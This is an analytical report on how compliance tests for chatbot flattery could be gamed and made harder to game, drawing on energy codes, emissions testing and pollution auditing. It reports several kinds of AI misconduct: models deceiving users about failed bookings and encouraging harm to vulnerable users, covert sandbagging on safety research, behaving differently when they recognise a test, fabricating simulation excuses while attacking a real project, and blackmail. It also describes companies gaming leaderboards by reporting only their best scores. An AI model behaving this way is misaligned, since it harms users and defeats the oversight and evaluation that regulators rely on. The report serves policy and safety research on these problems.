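Suppose a new code cuts $U$ in half, so officials predict a 50% saving. The new houses have 50% more outer surface than the old ones. Because they are cheaper to heat, their owners also keep them warmer, which raises the average temperature difference by 20%. The heat loss is then 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.2, or 90% of the old level, so the saving is only 10%. If gaps in the insulation increase the heat loss by another tenth, the saving almost disappears, even though an inspector would find the required insulation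 in every house.

The insulation still helped, because the same large, warm house would have used twice as much heat without it. The prediction assumed that nothing else would change. Economists call the extra heating a rebound effect. According to the American Economic Association, survey data suggested that it was not a big factor in California, so other explanations may matter more there. For example, forecasters may have overestimated how much energy older houses used, or builders might have added much of the insulation even without a code.

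### A limit based on energy bills

New York City's Local Law 97 avoids these predictions by using buildings' actual energy consumption. The law covers most buildings over 25,000 square feet. *When Is a Building Not a Building?*, by Hoffman, Golub and colleagues, explains that the city multiplies a building's annual use of each fuel by that fuel's carbon emissions rate. The city then compares the total with a limit based on the building's floor area and how it is used. The owner pays $268 for each ton above the limit.

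An apartment building of 100,000 square feet may emit up to 675 tons a year through 2029. If it emits 725 tons, the fine is $13,400. From 2030, the limit falls to about 335 tons, and the same emissions would cost the owner about $105,000 a year. The fine depends only on measured emissions, so the owner can choose to insulate the walls, replace the boiler or persuade the tenants to use less heat.

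Early reported compliance with Local Law 97 was high. In April 2026, the NYC Department of Buildings' *New Compliance Data Shows Impact of Local Law 97* reported that owners had filed for 93% of the covered private properties, leaving about 1,400 outstanding. *Strong compliance in first year of NYC's Local Law 97* (Burns, 2026) reported that the share had reached about 95% by September, and that 95% of those properties had met their emissions goals. Roughly 90% of all covered properties had therefore shown that they complied, and the city had begun to fine some of the others.

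However, most of them would have complied without changing anything. Smart Cities Dive reports that the Urban Green Council, a nonprofit, estimated from 2023 data that 92% of large buildings already met the limits due to start in 2024. The 2030 limits are harder to meet, and the council found from 2024 data that only 43% of covered buildings met them.

Canary Media's *Big-building decarbonization laws are producing results* reports early signs that the law is helping reduce energy use. Energy use in the city's large buildings had fallen for five straight years by 2023, before the first limits took effect. Some owners probably prepared early, but the effect of their efforts is hard to separate from other causes, such as better equipment or emptier offices. An office building that loses half its tenants uses less energy and may comply without becoming more efficient.

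#### What the meters leave open

Utilities send energy data to the reporting system automatically, so an owner would find it hard to understate consumption. Floor area is easier to dispute. The estimated compliance rate for offices rose before the law took effect partly because owners corrected their records. If the apartment building turned out to have 105,000 square feet instead of 100,000, its limit would rise by 34 tons even though the building hadn't saved any energy. An architect or engineer has to verify the floor area, but the owner hires that person.

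The city even struggled to define a building. Tax records, building identification numbers and energy meters often cover different combinations of structures, and several buildings may share one boiler. When mandatory reporting began in 2025, the city had no definitive count of the buildings the law covered. Owners disputed the records for about 15,000 identification numbers. A limit on chatbots would raise a similar question about what to count, because a company may offer thousands of characters that all run on the same model.

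Owners can also pay instead of reducing their emissions. They may offset up to 10% of their limit by funding improvements to affordable housing, at the same $268 a ton as the fine. Since August 2026, they have also been able to buy renewable energy credits to offset emissions from electricity. *Landlords can buy their way out of NYC's climate law* (Misdary, 2026) reports that there is no cap on the number of credits and that, according to advocates, they cost less than renovations or fines. Many owners say they cannot afford the renovations. Because owners can buy credits, a building's compliance no longer proves that the building itself improved, though the credits may still support clean energy elsewhere.

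The city lets owners of about 10,500 buildings, mostly affordable housing and houses of worship, either meet the 2030 emissions limit or install a prescribed set of energy-saving measures and report once. The second option means owners with little money don't have to guess which renovations will be enough. A chatbot law could similarly let small companies either meet a limit on flattery or adopt a fixed set of features, though someone would need to check that the features worked.

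### What these failures mean for chatbot rules

California's ban on praise "disproportionate to the context" leaves as much to judgment as New Zealand's "undue dampness" did. A vague goal can still work if regulators add examples and approved methods before companies build their products around a bad interpretation. Regulators also need a way to collect reports of harm from across the country, because dependence on a chatbot, like rot inside a wall, may take years to become obvious. Lawsuits may come too late if a small startup has already closed.

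The problem with the English fire tests could recur with chatbots even without fraud. A chatbot's behavior depends on its model, its instructions, its memory and the app around it, so testing only the model is like testing only the insulation. A startup that builds a companion app on another company's model could truthfully cite that model's low score for sycophancy, then instruct the model to be adoring. A certificate should therefore list the exact combination tested and expire when any part changes substantially. If the company chooses and pays the tester, the regulator should repeat some of the tests.

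The energy studies suggest testing a required feature first against the behavior it is meant to change. For example, a limit on memory might be worth keeping because it reduces flattery, even if it makes nobody less lonely. Finding out whether users were better off overall would require something closer to New York's energy data. In New York, the utility reads the meter, but with a chatbot, the company that has to comply usually holds the only complete record of what happened.

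## Could a company, or the AI system itself, game a compliance test?

A company could game a compliance test by tuning or choosing a version of its chatbot for the test, much as Meta did for a public ranking in 2025. A chatbot can also do better in tests than in ordinary use without anyone planning it. Training can teach it to treat a small group of users differently, as researchers have shown with simulated users. It may also recognize that it is being tested. Researchers have strong evidence that current models often do, and some evidence that this changes their behavior, but little evidence that they behave well in order to pass.

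Most of this evidence comes from rankings, experiments and safety tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as writing software. No company has yet had to pass a legal test for flattery.

### Choosing a version for the test

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, taking into account which opponents it beat. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their matches.

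In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored near the top of LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The ranked version was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one developers could download. Meta mentioned this in a note to its announcement, but the site's organizers said Meta should have been clearer. When they later ranked the released version, it placed far lower. A car maker does something similar when it fits low-resistance tires only to the car it sends for testing.

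Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies enter many unnamed versions of their models at once and publish only the score they preferred, which is a less visible way to influence the ranking. Meta had 27 such versions on the main ranking shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The team found no unnamed versions from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers had an interest in the result because they worked for Cohere, a competitor that had asked the organizers why its own model appeared so rarely, but the team also tested the effect directly.

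They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organizers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margin of error on each score was about 20 points, so chance can explain the difference. Still, a company that published only the higher score would have passed four competitors without improving anything. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In the team's simulations, the advantage of publishing only the best score grew with the number of versions. The paper is inconsistent about the size of this advantage, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

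Luck could help a company meet a legal limit in the same way. Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 6% of its replies, the limit is 5%, and a perfect grader checks 1,000 replies. The chatbot has about a 10% chance of passing. If the company tests ten equally flattering versions, each on new prompts, the chance that at least one will pass is about 65%, and with 27 versions it is about 94%.

A company can also train its model on questions like those in a test. Singh and colleagues trained several copies of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. On a benchmark of similar questions, the win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. Performance on other tasks improved much less.

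Much of this is ordinary engineering. Developers often finish with several candidates that are good at different things and must choose one. Training on real users' questions can also make a chatbot more useful. A score is misleading when a company reports the best of many noisy scores as if it were the only one, or when customers get a different version from the one tested. A regulator who sees one good score can't tell how many attempts the company made. Under California's SB 1119, a company also chooses its own evaluations, so it could select a favorable test as well as a favorable version.

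### How training can create a gap by accident

A developer can unintentionally produce a chatbot that passes tests but harms some users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed how this could happen when a company trains a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

The researchers started with a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and supplied the clicks. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the Meta model toward replies the simulated users had approved and away from those they had disapproved, then used the updated model in the next round.

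The scenarios covered four kinds of use:

- A user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing.
- A user asks for a booking, but the chatbot's booking tool fails.
- A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- A user asks about a political issue and reveals an opinion.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and theft, report failed bookings as successful, leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agree with extreme political views.

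#### Targeting 2% of users

In those experiments every simulated user rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic for therapy because many real people would prefer honest advice to encouragement. The team repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding encouragement. The chatbot received background information hinting that these users were gullible or too dependent on it, and that the others were independent. After training, it encouraged the vulnerable users' harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The pattern also appeared when the background information did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

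Training that rewards approval pushes a chatbot to distinguish between users, even if nobody tells it to look for vulnerable people. Suppose, as a simplification, that the vulnerable 2% of users approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98% of users, one that encourages everyone pleases 2%, and one that can tell the groups apart can please everyone.

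Standard tests mostly missed the change. The team tested its trained models on two sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language. Even the models trained entirely on users who rewarded bad replies often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of users had rewarded bad replies, there was no difference from the scores before training. The benchmarks did not contain the cues that set off the harmful behavior.

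Such a chatbot could also meet a numerical limit. If a regulator tested it on 1,000 conversations with a representative group of users, about 20 would involve vulnerable people. The chatbot could give all 20 a harmful reply and score 2%, well below a 5% limit. For a product with 500 million weekly users, 2% would be 10 million people.

#### Remedies that hid the problem

The team tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. The therapy chatbot remained harmful even when these examples made up 75% of the data, but the models did better on the benchmarks. A company that relied on those benchmarks would have concluded that the safety examples had worked.

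Another attempt used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the chatbot switched from lying about failed bookings to discouraging users from booking at all, which a grader checking only for lies would count as an improvement. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Language models could recognize the most obvious harmful replies when the team showed them conversations like those used in training. But only the company has those conversations. An outside tester who doesn't know which users trigger the behavior could ask thousands of questions without seeing it.

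#### What later evidence adds

The experiments involved no real users, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Real people also reveal their vulnerabilities less clearly than a written background does. The results show that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not that any commercial chatbot targets people.

Later evidence supports parts of the argument. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which rewarded the same kind of clicks, came five months after the study. Its flattery became public within days because it reached so many people, whereas behavior confined to 2% of users would have been much harder to notice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a user profile increases inappropriate agreement, which shows that finished models respond to information about who is asking, but not that they single out vulnerable people.

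OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks described as safety research, but about 16% when the same kind of work was described as research on making AI more capable. The model's output did not disclose that the work was worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during training, and the company could not find the exact cause. The finding does not involve flattery, but it shows that training can make a commercial model's behavior depend on context in ways that its developer neither planned nor noticed at first.

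### Recognizing a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. News reports often fail to separate three claims that need different evidence: that a model suspects it is being tested, that this suspicion changes its behavior, and that it changes its behavior in order to pass.

#### Suspecting a test

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well AI models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to tell them apart. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 50%. The best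 score was 83% overall and 95% on transcripts of agents at work, so tests of agents seem easier to recognize than tests of ordinary conversation.

Li and colleagues then tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored higher than that company's older models. The researchers also corrected two flaws in the earlier method. The first was that a question that worked well for one model could leave another scoring close to chance. The second was that models from all three companies tended to judge conversations written by Claude as real, regardless of who had been talking to it, so some apparent errors in recognizing tests were reactions to writing style.

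These experiments show what models can do when someone asks them. To learn whether models raise the possibility unprompted, researchers usually read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, does this when it tests models before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some were weakening faster than expected.

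In one study, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further and wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

Chinese models also went from almost no evaluation awareness to near American levels within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, the Singapore laboratory behind that finding, gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60%.

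A model can suspect it is being tested for innocent reasons. Many tests look artificial, and a model that says so is right. When UK AISI built a more realistic simulation of a coding agent inside an AI company, models considered the possibility of a test much less often. Changes in style can also raise the number of remarks about testing. The online summary *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 30% rise in such remarks from an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the rise mostly to more frequent refusals and new ways of phrasing them, with little change in how the model reasoned about tests.

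*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* points out that some models also say they are in a simulation when they are doing real work. If a model suspects a test nearly all the time, the suspicion doesn't help it tell tests from ordinary use. The 96% figure would therefore be more informative alongside the same figure for real conversations.

A model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite work in which models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, though there was no obvious sign that they were unaware of being tested. Counting such remarks therefore probably understates how often models recognize tests, even if some of the remarks are mistaken.

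#### When suspicion would distort a result

Suspicion distorts a compliance test only if it is more common in tests than in real use and also changes the behavior that the test measures. Suppose a chatbot suspects a test in a share $t$ of test conversations and a share $u$ of real ones. It flatters users at a rate of $a$ when it suspects a test and $b$ when it does not. The test then measures a rate of $ta + (1-t)b$, while real users experience $ua + (1-u)b$. The test understates flattery by the difference:

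$$\text{real rate} - \text{measured rate} = (t-u)(b-a)$$

For example, a chatbot might classify 76% of test conversations and 15% of real ones as tests, which would fit the best score in Li and colleagues' study. If it flatters users in 2% of replies when it classifies a conversation as a test and 8% otherwise, the test measures a flattery rate of about 3.4% and the chatbot passes a 5% limit. In real conversations, it flatters users in about 7.1% of replies.

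The gap would be zero if the same chatbot suspected a test in 96% of all conversations, including real ones, or if it flattered people equally whether or not it suspected a test. If suspicion made the chatbot flatter more, perhaps because it guessed that the test was about kindness, the test would overstate the problem.

#### Behaving differently

Experiments show that signs of a test can make a model behave better or worse. The clearest improvement comes from a quick and tentative study of Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The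 same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

The sentence mentioned both the test and its subject, so Fable 5.2 may have treated it as a hint about how to behave. The model also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws, so it was not honest in every test.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, examined how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for substantially raised its success rate when the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it when the purpose was wrong.

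The study also compared the agents' test results with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often guessed the wrong purpose. A manufacturer that games a test makes its product look better than it is, but these agents looked worse, so a regulator using such a test could fail a company whose product was acceptable in practice.

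Research at Google DeepMind supports the same conclusion. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on AI testing, describes how Gemini models took more unethical actions when they interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a contest. In one case, the model reasoned that blackmail was the intended solution. The essay also cites an earlier study by OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research, in which reasoning about being evaluated reduced covert misbehavior. A model's behavior seems to depend more on what it thinks the scenario is for than on whether it thinks the scenario is real.

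Models may also use the idea of a simulation as an excuse. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project whose developers were not involved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. That would be surprising if the belief in a simulation had caused the attacks.

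Newer models behaved better in the replays. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI, which both have good access to the models, disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. A regulator comparing two versions of a companion chatbot could have the same trouble explaining an improvement.

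Researchers can investigate whether test awareness affects a model's behavior by altering the model's internal activity. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which weakening or strengthening signals associated with test awareness changed safety-related behavior. These experiments provide better evidence of cause than a remark in the model's reasoning, but altering one signal can disturb other parts of the model.

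Anthropic has measured how often such signals seem to matter. It had an investigator with access to the model's internal activity review transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no indication of whether these choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. Nobody can correct the audit's results for the effect of test awareness without that information.

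These experiments involved agents that cheat, attack or ignore restrictions, usually in elaborate scenarios, and none measured flattery or emotional manipulation. A message about a quarrel with a sister may be harder to recognize as a test, especially if the testers took it from a real conversation, but a string of messages praising obviously terrible business plans might quickly reveal its purpose. To learn whether signs of a test change a chatbot's behavior, researchers could send it the same personal messages with and without those signs and compare how often it flatters the user.

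#### Trying to pass

It is harder to show that a model behaves a certain way in order to pass, because a change in behavior could have other explanations. A chatbot that becomes more careful after reading the word "benchmark" may have learned from its training data that careful answers usually follow that word. Fable 5.2's lower cheating rate could come from either a strategy to pass or a learned association.

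The closest evidence comes from a model's reasoning during training. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes an episode in which Fable 5.2 believed the published answer to a question was wrong but expected it to be marked correct. The model reasoned that the honest answer would score lower, and it gave the published one. Anthropic, which reported the episode, said the model had considered whether a high score would protect its honesty from being trained away, but seemed to dismiss that idea before answering. The company did not judge the episode misaligned.

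In that case the model reasoned about how to score well and then acted on that reasoning. But this was one training episode with a known answer key, so it does not show that the model would hide from a regulator a tendency to flatter people.

A model's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of what produced its reply. Williams and colleagues asked their manipulative chatbots to reason before replying and found that the chatbots almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Training had rewarded the advice, and the justifications seemed to follow from the advice. A model that writes about passing a test could likewise be giving a plausible explanation for behavior with another cause. A model could also have learned to do better in tests without mentioning them in its reasoning.

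Anthropic's guidelines say that Claude may point out a suspected test but should act as if the consequences could be real. If a model followed them perfectly, it could mention testing in every conversation and a regulator would still get an accurate result.

### Why there may be no defeat device to find

A special version of a chatbot made for a compliance test would leave evidence that investigators could trace to people, as Volkswagen's stored test profiles did. The other kinds of gap between a chatbot's behavior in tests and in ordinary use might not leave such evidence.

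| How the gap arises | Whether anyone has to intend it | What an investigator might find |
|---|---|---|
| The company submits a special version | Usually | A separate model or set of instructions, and messages about why the company made it |
| The company reports the best of many results | Not always | Records of the other versions and their scores |
| Training teaches the chatbot to target some users | No | The reward used in training, and conversations with the affected users |
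| The model recognizes the test | No | Worse behavior in real use, and internal signals linked to test awareness |

A model can learn behavior in training that doesn't appear in any code investigators could read. Williams and colleagues compare their result to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model and only certain inputs trigger. In their experiments, ordinary training created the hidden behavior without an attacker.

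A model's internal signals may help investigators, but they are weaker evidence than Volkswagen's code. A signal that grows stronger during tests could mean only that the model has detected something artificial. Investigators would have to change the signal and see whether the amount of flattery changed with it. For most commercial models, only the company can give them the access to do this.

The absence of an engineer who intended to cheat would matter less if the law defined gaming by its effect. American emissions rules come close to this, and General Motors paid a fine over its Cadillac repair even though the repair was meant to stop the engine from stalling. Under a similar chatbot law, regulators could check whether the product flatters real users much more than it flattered the testers.

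An accidental gap can also become deliberate. If a company measures more flattery in its customers' conversations than in its compliance test and keeps selling the product based on the test, its managers have chosen to accept the gap, and documents may reveal that choice. A company that suspects such a gap therefore has a reason not to measure it.

Repeated testing could favor models that recognize tests, even if the company has no such aim. Suppose a company develops ten versions that all flatter real users in 8% of replies, but one recognizes the compliance test and flatters in only 3% there. That version is the most likely to pass a 5% limit, so the company releases it, perhaps believing it chose the least flattering version.

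## What would make a compliance test harder to game?

Most ways of gaming a compliance test depend on a difference between the test and ordinary use. In-use measurement, done while real customers use the product, removes much of that difference, as on-road tests did for cars. But it requires someone to examine people's private conversations, and some harms would still go unnoticed, so regulators would need other remedies too.

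| Remedy | What it makes harder | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced tests with new prompts | Special versions and training on the test | A model that recognizes the test |
| Samples of real conversations | Special versions and test recognition | Very rare failures and slow harm |
| Long-term comparison groups | Improving a score without helping users | Harm to a small minority |
| Auditors the company neither chooses nor pays | Lenient audits | Errors that all graders share |
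| Incident reports | Avoiding questions that would reveal a problem | Harm that users enjoy or don't notice |
| Access for researchers | Publishing only favorable experiments | Anything missing from the data |
| Penalties for a gap between tested and ordinary behavior | Doing better in tests, for whatever reason | Gaps too small to distinguish from chance |

### Tests a company can't prepare for

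A regulator who tests a chatbot through ordinary accounts, without warning, gets the same version customers get. If the regulator also writes new prompts each time, the company gains little by training its model on old ones. But the new prompts have to be about as difficult as the old ones, or the same chatbot could fail one year and pass the next.

A second test removes most of the benefit of luck. In the earlier example, a company with ten versions of an overly flattering chatbot had a 65% chance that at least one would pass. If the regulator retests the winner on 1,000 new replies, that version has a 10% chance of passing again, so the company's overall chance falls to about 6.5%.

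Regulators would also have to keep testing after a chatbot's release. Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that companies now change AI systems so often that a system has probably changed by the time human assessors finish. They propose software that checks compliance continuously.

Surprise works only against the company. The model may still recognize a test from the way the prompts are written.

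### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test that is much harder for models to recognize. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user message and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehavior, such as producing banned sexual content or lying about tool use. After the release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the results with its pre-release forecast.

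When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 which conversations looked like evaluations, it picked 5.4% of the real ones, 5.1% of the replayed ones, and almost 100% of conventional tests, such as coding benchmarks. Suppose again that a chatbot flatters users in 2% of replies when it suspects a test and 8% when it doesn't. With those rates of suspicion, it would flatter real users in about 7.7% of replies. A replay test would also measure about 7.7%, while a conventional test would measure about 2%.

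In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations to evaluate forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. For banned content whose rate changed substantially after a release, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with only 7 for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

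But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was for how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator and present this as a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated software and the real product, which engineers may be able to reduce.

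The replayed conversations also leave out some people whom legislators want to protect. OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it train on their data, and excluded Temporary Chats. Someone confiding in a chatbot about a mental illness may well have opted out of training or used a Temporary Chat. The test also grades only a single reply, so it can't show how a user would have responded to flattery or what the chatbot would have written next.

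Outside auditors can run a weaker version of the test. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. With the larger error, a chatbot with a true rate of 5% could score about 2% or 12%, so the test is accurate enough to catch only a company far over the limit.

### How many real conversations to sample

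After release, a regulator can grade a random sample of the conversations customers actually had. If a share $p$ of conversations breaks the rule, the chance of seeing at least one violation among $n$ random conversations is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, the regulator needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If one conversation in 1,000 breaks the rule, that comes to about 3,000 conversations.

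Finding a violation takes far fewer conversations than measuring how common violations are. If the 3,000 conversations contain three violations, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2 and 2.9 per 1,000. To estimate it to within about 20%, the regulator would need to find around 100 violations, which means grading about 100,000 conversations.

A low overall violation rate can also hide a chatbot that targets vulnerable people. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and the chatbot breaks the rule in one in 20 of their conversations but never with anyone else. If everyone uses it equally, the overall rate is one in 1,000. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would include about 60 with vulnerable users and have a 95% chance of containing a violation. A regulator who could identify those users would have the same chance after sampling only 60 of their conversations. But identifying them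 requires sensitive information, and the chatbot may be responding to a trait that nobody thought to check.

### Scores that resist mixing

A company might also improve its score by running two bad models and sending each conversation to one of them at random. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove that regulators can design a system that deters every failing company and attracts every passing one if and only if the set of failing results meets two conditions. Any random mixture of failing results must also fail, and so must any result that failing products can get arbitrarily close to.

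Developers can't meet a limit on an average rate by mixing models that each exceed it. If one model flatters users in 6% of replies and another in 8%, every mixture of the two has a rate between 6% and 8%, so none can meet a 5% limit.

Limiting manipulation of the worst-treated group does not make a compliance test harder to game. For example, a rule might allow at most 5% flattery toward each of two groups, teenagers and adults.

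| Product | Flattery toward teenagers | Flattery toward adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 7% | Fails |
| Model B | 7% | 1% | Fails |
| Half of conversations to each | 4% | 4% | Passes |

The company passes without improving either model. Whether this is cheating depends on how it mixes the models. If it picks one at random for each conversation, teenagers encounter less flattery than Model B alone would give them. If it assigns each user permanently to one model, half the teenagers get flattery in 7% of replies, even though the average for teenagers is still 4%.

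Checklists have the same weakness. If a law set separate limits for flattery and for pleading with users to stay, a company could mix a chatbot that flatters too much with one that pleads too much and stay within both limits. New York's and California's laws contain long lists of unwanted behaviors, so this weakness could matter if regulators attached a numerical limit to each. A limit of zero avoids the problem, because a mixture of two chatbots that sometimes flatter still sometimes flatters. But a zero limit doesn't meet the second condition, since no finite test can distinguish a chatbot that never flatters from one that almost never does.

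Singh, Rodemann and colleagues suggest two solutions, each with a drawback. Regulators could reject every result that a mixture of failing products might produce, but they would also reject an honest company whose single model scored 4% for both groups. Or they could replace the worst-group limit with a weighted average that counts teenagers' conversations more heavily. Companies couldn't get around that rule by mixing products, but a good score with adults could compensate for a bad one with teenagers.

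The proposed system would also discourage companies from trying many versions of a chatbot. Each company pays a fee to enter the market, and its test results determine how much it may earn there. If a bad chatbot has a 10% chance of passing and a license is worth $10 million, any fee above $1 million means each attempt loses money on average. Entering ten versions would only increase the expected loss. But a fee that large could also deter an honest startup.

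The proof assumes that the test samples the same behavior that customers get, so it doesn't help against a model that recognizes tests.

### Comparison groups that skip a new feature

Even a perfect sample of conversations shows only what the chatbot wrote, not whether people ended up worse off. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends using long-term comparison groups to measure such harm. It covers the algorithms that choose what people see on social media and streaming services, but the method could also work for chatbots.

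Many platforms already keep a holdout group, a set of users who don't receive design changes, to compare with users who do. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to run these comparisons continuously, for at least 12 months at a time. Platforms would have to publish the combined results without identifying anyone, and an independent party would audit the experiments.

Publication is meant to change what companies build. A platform that increased use by making people unhappy would have to publish figures showing that its users were less satisfied than those who never received the change. Satisfaction would be a poor measure for a flattering chatbot, because people often prefer flattery. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) suggests measuring instead whether meaningful numbers of users regret their experiences on the platform.

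Long comparisons can also reveal problems that separate experiments miss. Spotify's *Holdout group* reports that changes that each looked good in their own experiment sometimes did harm when they accumulated over months. OpenAI's GPT-4o update had a similar problem.

This method also makes test recognition largely irrelevant. Every conversation in both groups is real, so the model has no artificial test to notice.

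A chatbot company can't just leave some people on an old model for a year, though. Newer models are usually more capable, so people might be happier with the new one even if it flattered them more. A fairer comparison would change only how much the model flatters people, as in the trials described earlier. Researchers would also have to follow up with people who quit, because if the unhappiest users leave, the remaining ones look content. A startup may have too few users for this kind of study.

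The institute argues that the EU's Digital Services Act, which already requires large platforms to assess risks and undergo independent audits, could support such experiments. According to the *Knight Georgetown Institute Annual Report 2025* (2026), the European Commission has used concepts from *Better Feeds* in its guidelines on protecting minors.

### Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

The best evidence on auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Starting in 1996, highly polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

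Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
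- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, including 73% with readings just below it. When independent engineers measured the same smoke, 59% of the plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

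The reform made such false reports about 80% less likely. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from more honest firms joining the reform. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the reform still put 39% of plants just below the limit for particles, while the engineers found only 14% there.

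Plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings that met the limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases just above the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behavior mainly where plants expected a serious penalty.

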